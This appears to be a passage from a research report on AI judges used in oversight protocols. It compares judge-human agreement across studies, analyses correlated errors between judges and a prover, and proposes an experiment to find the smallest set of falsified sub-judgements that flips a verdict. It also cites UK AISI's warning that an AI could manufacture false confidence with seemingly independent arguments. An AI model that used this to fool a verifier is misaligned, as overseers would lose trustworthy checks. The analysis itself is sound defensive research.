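Three studies fall between these two. People and a model annotated the reasoning of AI systems in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), checked answers to mostly objective questions in *RouterWorld* (2026), and labelled undesirable behaviour in model responses in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026).

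The last column of the table gives the margin a majority count would need at each rate. If a model disagrees with people on 3.8% of complaints and attributes more than 53.8% of them to late delivery, people would also attribute a majority to late delivery, whichever complaints they disagree on.

| Study | Judge agrees with people | People agree with each other | Share of yes answers the judge must find |
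|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 96.2% | 99.8% | 53.8% |
| *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* | 95.7% | 92.6% | 54.3% |
| *RouterWorld* | 92.0% (with the majority of six experts) | 95.0% | 58.0% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 88.9% | 63.3% |
| *GDPval* | 66% | 71% | 84% |

The verifier's spot checks also need some margin between the disagreement rate and the share of wrong answers the task allows. With a disagreement rate of 3.8% and a 1% chance of each kind of error, the earlier formula for a threshold test gives about 960 checks if the task allows 10% wrong answers, and about 12,800 if it allows 5%. For the contract, which allows none, the same rate would mean about 76 wrong answers in 2,000 passages.

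A single error rate can hide large differences between types of question. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the one correct response out of four. The best model at the time averaged 84.1%, where guessing would give 25%. It scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. If most of a computation's questions are the harder type, the average error rate is too low.

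The rate also depends on whose judgement is the target. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 13 studies in which models agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, a model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

People agree most on narrowly defined questions. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) finds that high published agreement comes almost entirely from trained raters with a fixed codebook. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three graders with a background in tax law all agreed on only 3 of 20 statements. If two lawyers disagree on 11% of questions, a verdict that can change when 5% of the answers change may depend on which lawyer answers. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that a meaningful result should tolerate some changed answers, but it doesn't show that real tasks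 tolerate them.

### Do different judges make the same mistakes?

Whether a majority vote helps depends on how often judges are wrong about the same question. If two judges have error rates e₁ and e₂ and disagree on a fraction d of yes-or-no questions, both are wrong on a fraction (e₁ + e₂ − d)/2 of them. If their errors were independent, this fraction would be e₁e₂.

Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If all three are wrong on the same 5% of questions and their other errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on 5.8%, and adding more models of the same kind can't bring this below 5%. Any two models would disagree on 18% of questions in the first case but on only about 9.5% in the second. For a given error rate, close agreement between models therefore suggests that they share mistakes.

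How often models agree with people doesn't show how often different models make the same mistake, but the figures in *EUDAIMONIA* allow a similar calculation for a model and a person. Two people and a model each labelled the same 90 responses. The people disagreed on 10, and on each of those the model necessarily disagreed with one of them. The model had 24 disagreements with individual people, so the other 14 must come from 7 responses where it disagreed with both.

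When one of the two people is the target, the model and the other person both differ from the target on an average of 5 of the 90 responses, whereas independent errors would coincide on about 1.3. The correlation between their errors is about 0.38. Part of it arises because the target person also makes slips, and the other two then both differ from the target. The sample is small, but the model and the second person are clearly not independent checks on the first.

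In MKA, the experts almost never disagree with each other, so when the judge disagrees with one expert, it nearly always disagrees with all of them. Asking more experts wouldn't remove these disagreements. In the opposite pattern, a model agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. We would expect this if people make independent mistakes and the model stays close to their consensus.

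Some judges also tend to err in one direction. In *RouterWorld*, the judge differed from the experts' majority on 12 of 150 answers, and its precision and recall imply that about ten of these were correct answers it had rejected. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the automated judge was on average 6.4 percentage points more lenient than people, which is the dangerous direction for the contract. Other differences vary from one panel of judges to the next, and voting can reduce this variation. In *AgentStripes* (2026), 42 of 318 ratings changed when a new panel rated AI agents from the same evidence.

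A prover and a judge may also share blind spots. Malik and colleagues found that training can suffer badly when the reward model comes from a different model family than the model it trains. This gives developers a reason to use related models, which plausibly make similar mistakes. Singh and colleagues used a judge from OpenAI to avoid favouring Google's models. They saw no sign that it favoured its own family, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models they tested. This is weak evidence because Astra might have scored even lower with another judge.

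UK AISI's list of open problems includes how to tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent. The institute warns that an AI system could create false confidence by offering many arguments that seem separate but come from the same source.

### Which verdicts survive wrong answers?

Honest disagreement over many small judgements seems to have little effect on their total. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters disagreed on several criteria for students' answers, but their total scores were stable. In MKA, the judge's scores for whole tasks correlated at 0.966 with the experts' scores.

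Even when a document's total score is stable, a few wrong judgments can change whether it passes. An average MKA task has about 71 criteria, weighted from 1 to 5, for a total of about 187 points. Suppose a document needs 70% to pass and deserves 67%. It is about six points short, so a prover may have to falsify only two criteria (2.8%). The judge's disagreement rate of 3.8% corresponds to between two and three criteria per task, so the judge could also pass the document by mistake. If the document deserves 50% and its failures are spread evenly over the weights, the prover has to falsify about nine criteria (13%).

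The digit experiment by Guan and colleagues shows that a 2026 protocol can run with a trained model as the oracle. It doesn't show whether legal or medical reviews are robust. UK AISI expects accidental mistakes to do less damage than intentional ones, so a test of such reviews should measure both:

1. Collect a few hundred completed reviews, for example of insurance claims, in which experts recorded every sub-judgement and a fixed rule turns these into a verdict.
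2. Change a random 1% of the sub-judgements, then 2%, 5% and 10%. If later questions depend on a changed answer, ask them again. Record how often the verdict flips.
3. Search for the smallest set of changes that flips each verdict. For a weighted total, this means starting with the heaviest criteria that can move the score in the right direction. For reviews with adaptive questions, an AI model could do the search.
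4. Replace the experts' answers with a trained model's, which keeps the actual pattern of its errors, and count the flips again.

Testing only random changes would make some reviews look safer than they are. In the document that deserves 67%, about two thirds of the criteria are passes, so random changes mostly lower the score and rarely produce a false pass. A prover could produce one with only two well-chosen changes. The search in step 3 estimates the ε that a robust protocol could use for each review, though an incomplete search may overestimate it. Step 4 shows how much of that margin the model's own mistakes use up. If a complete search of 300 randomly chosen reviews found that changing 5% of the answers could not flip any of them, that would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar reviews are that fragile.
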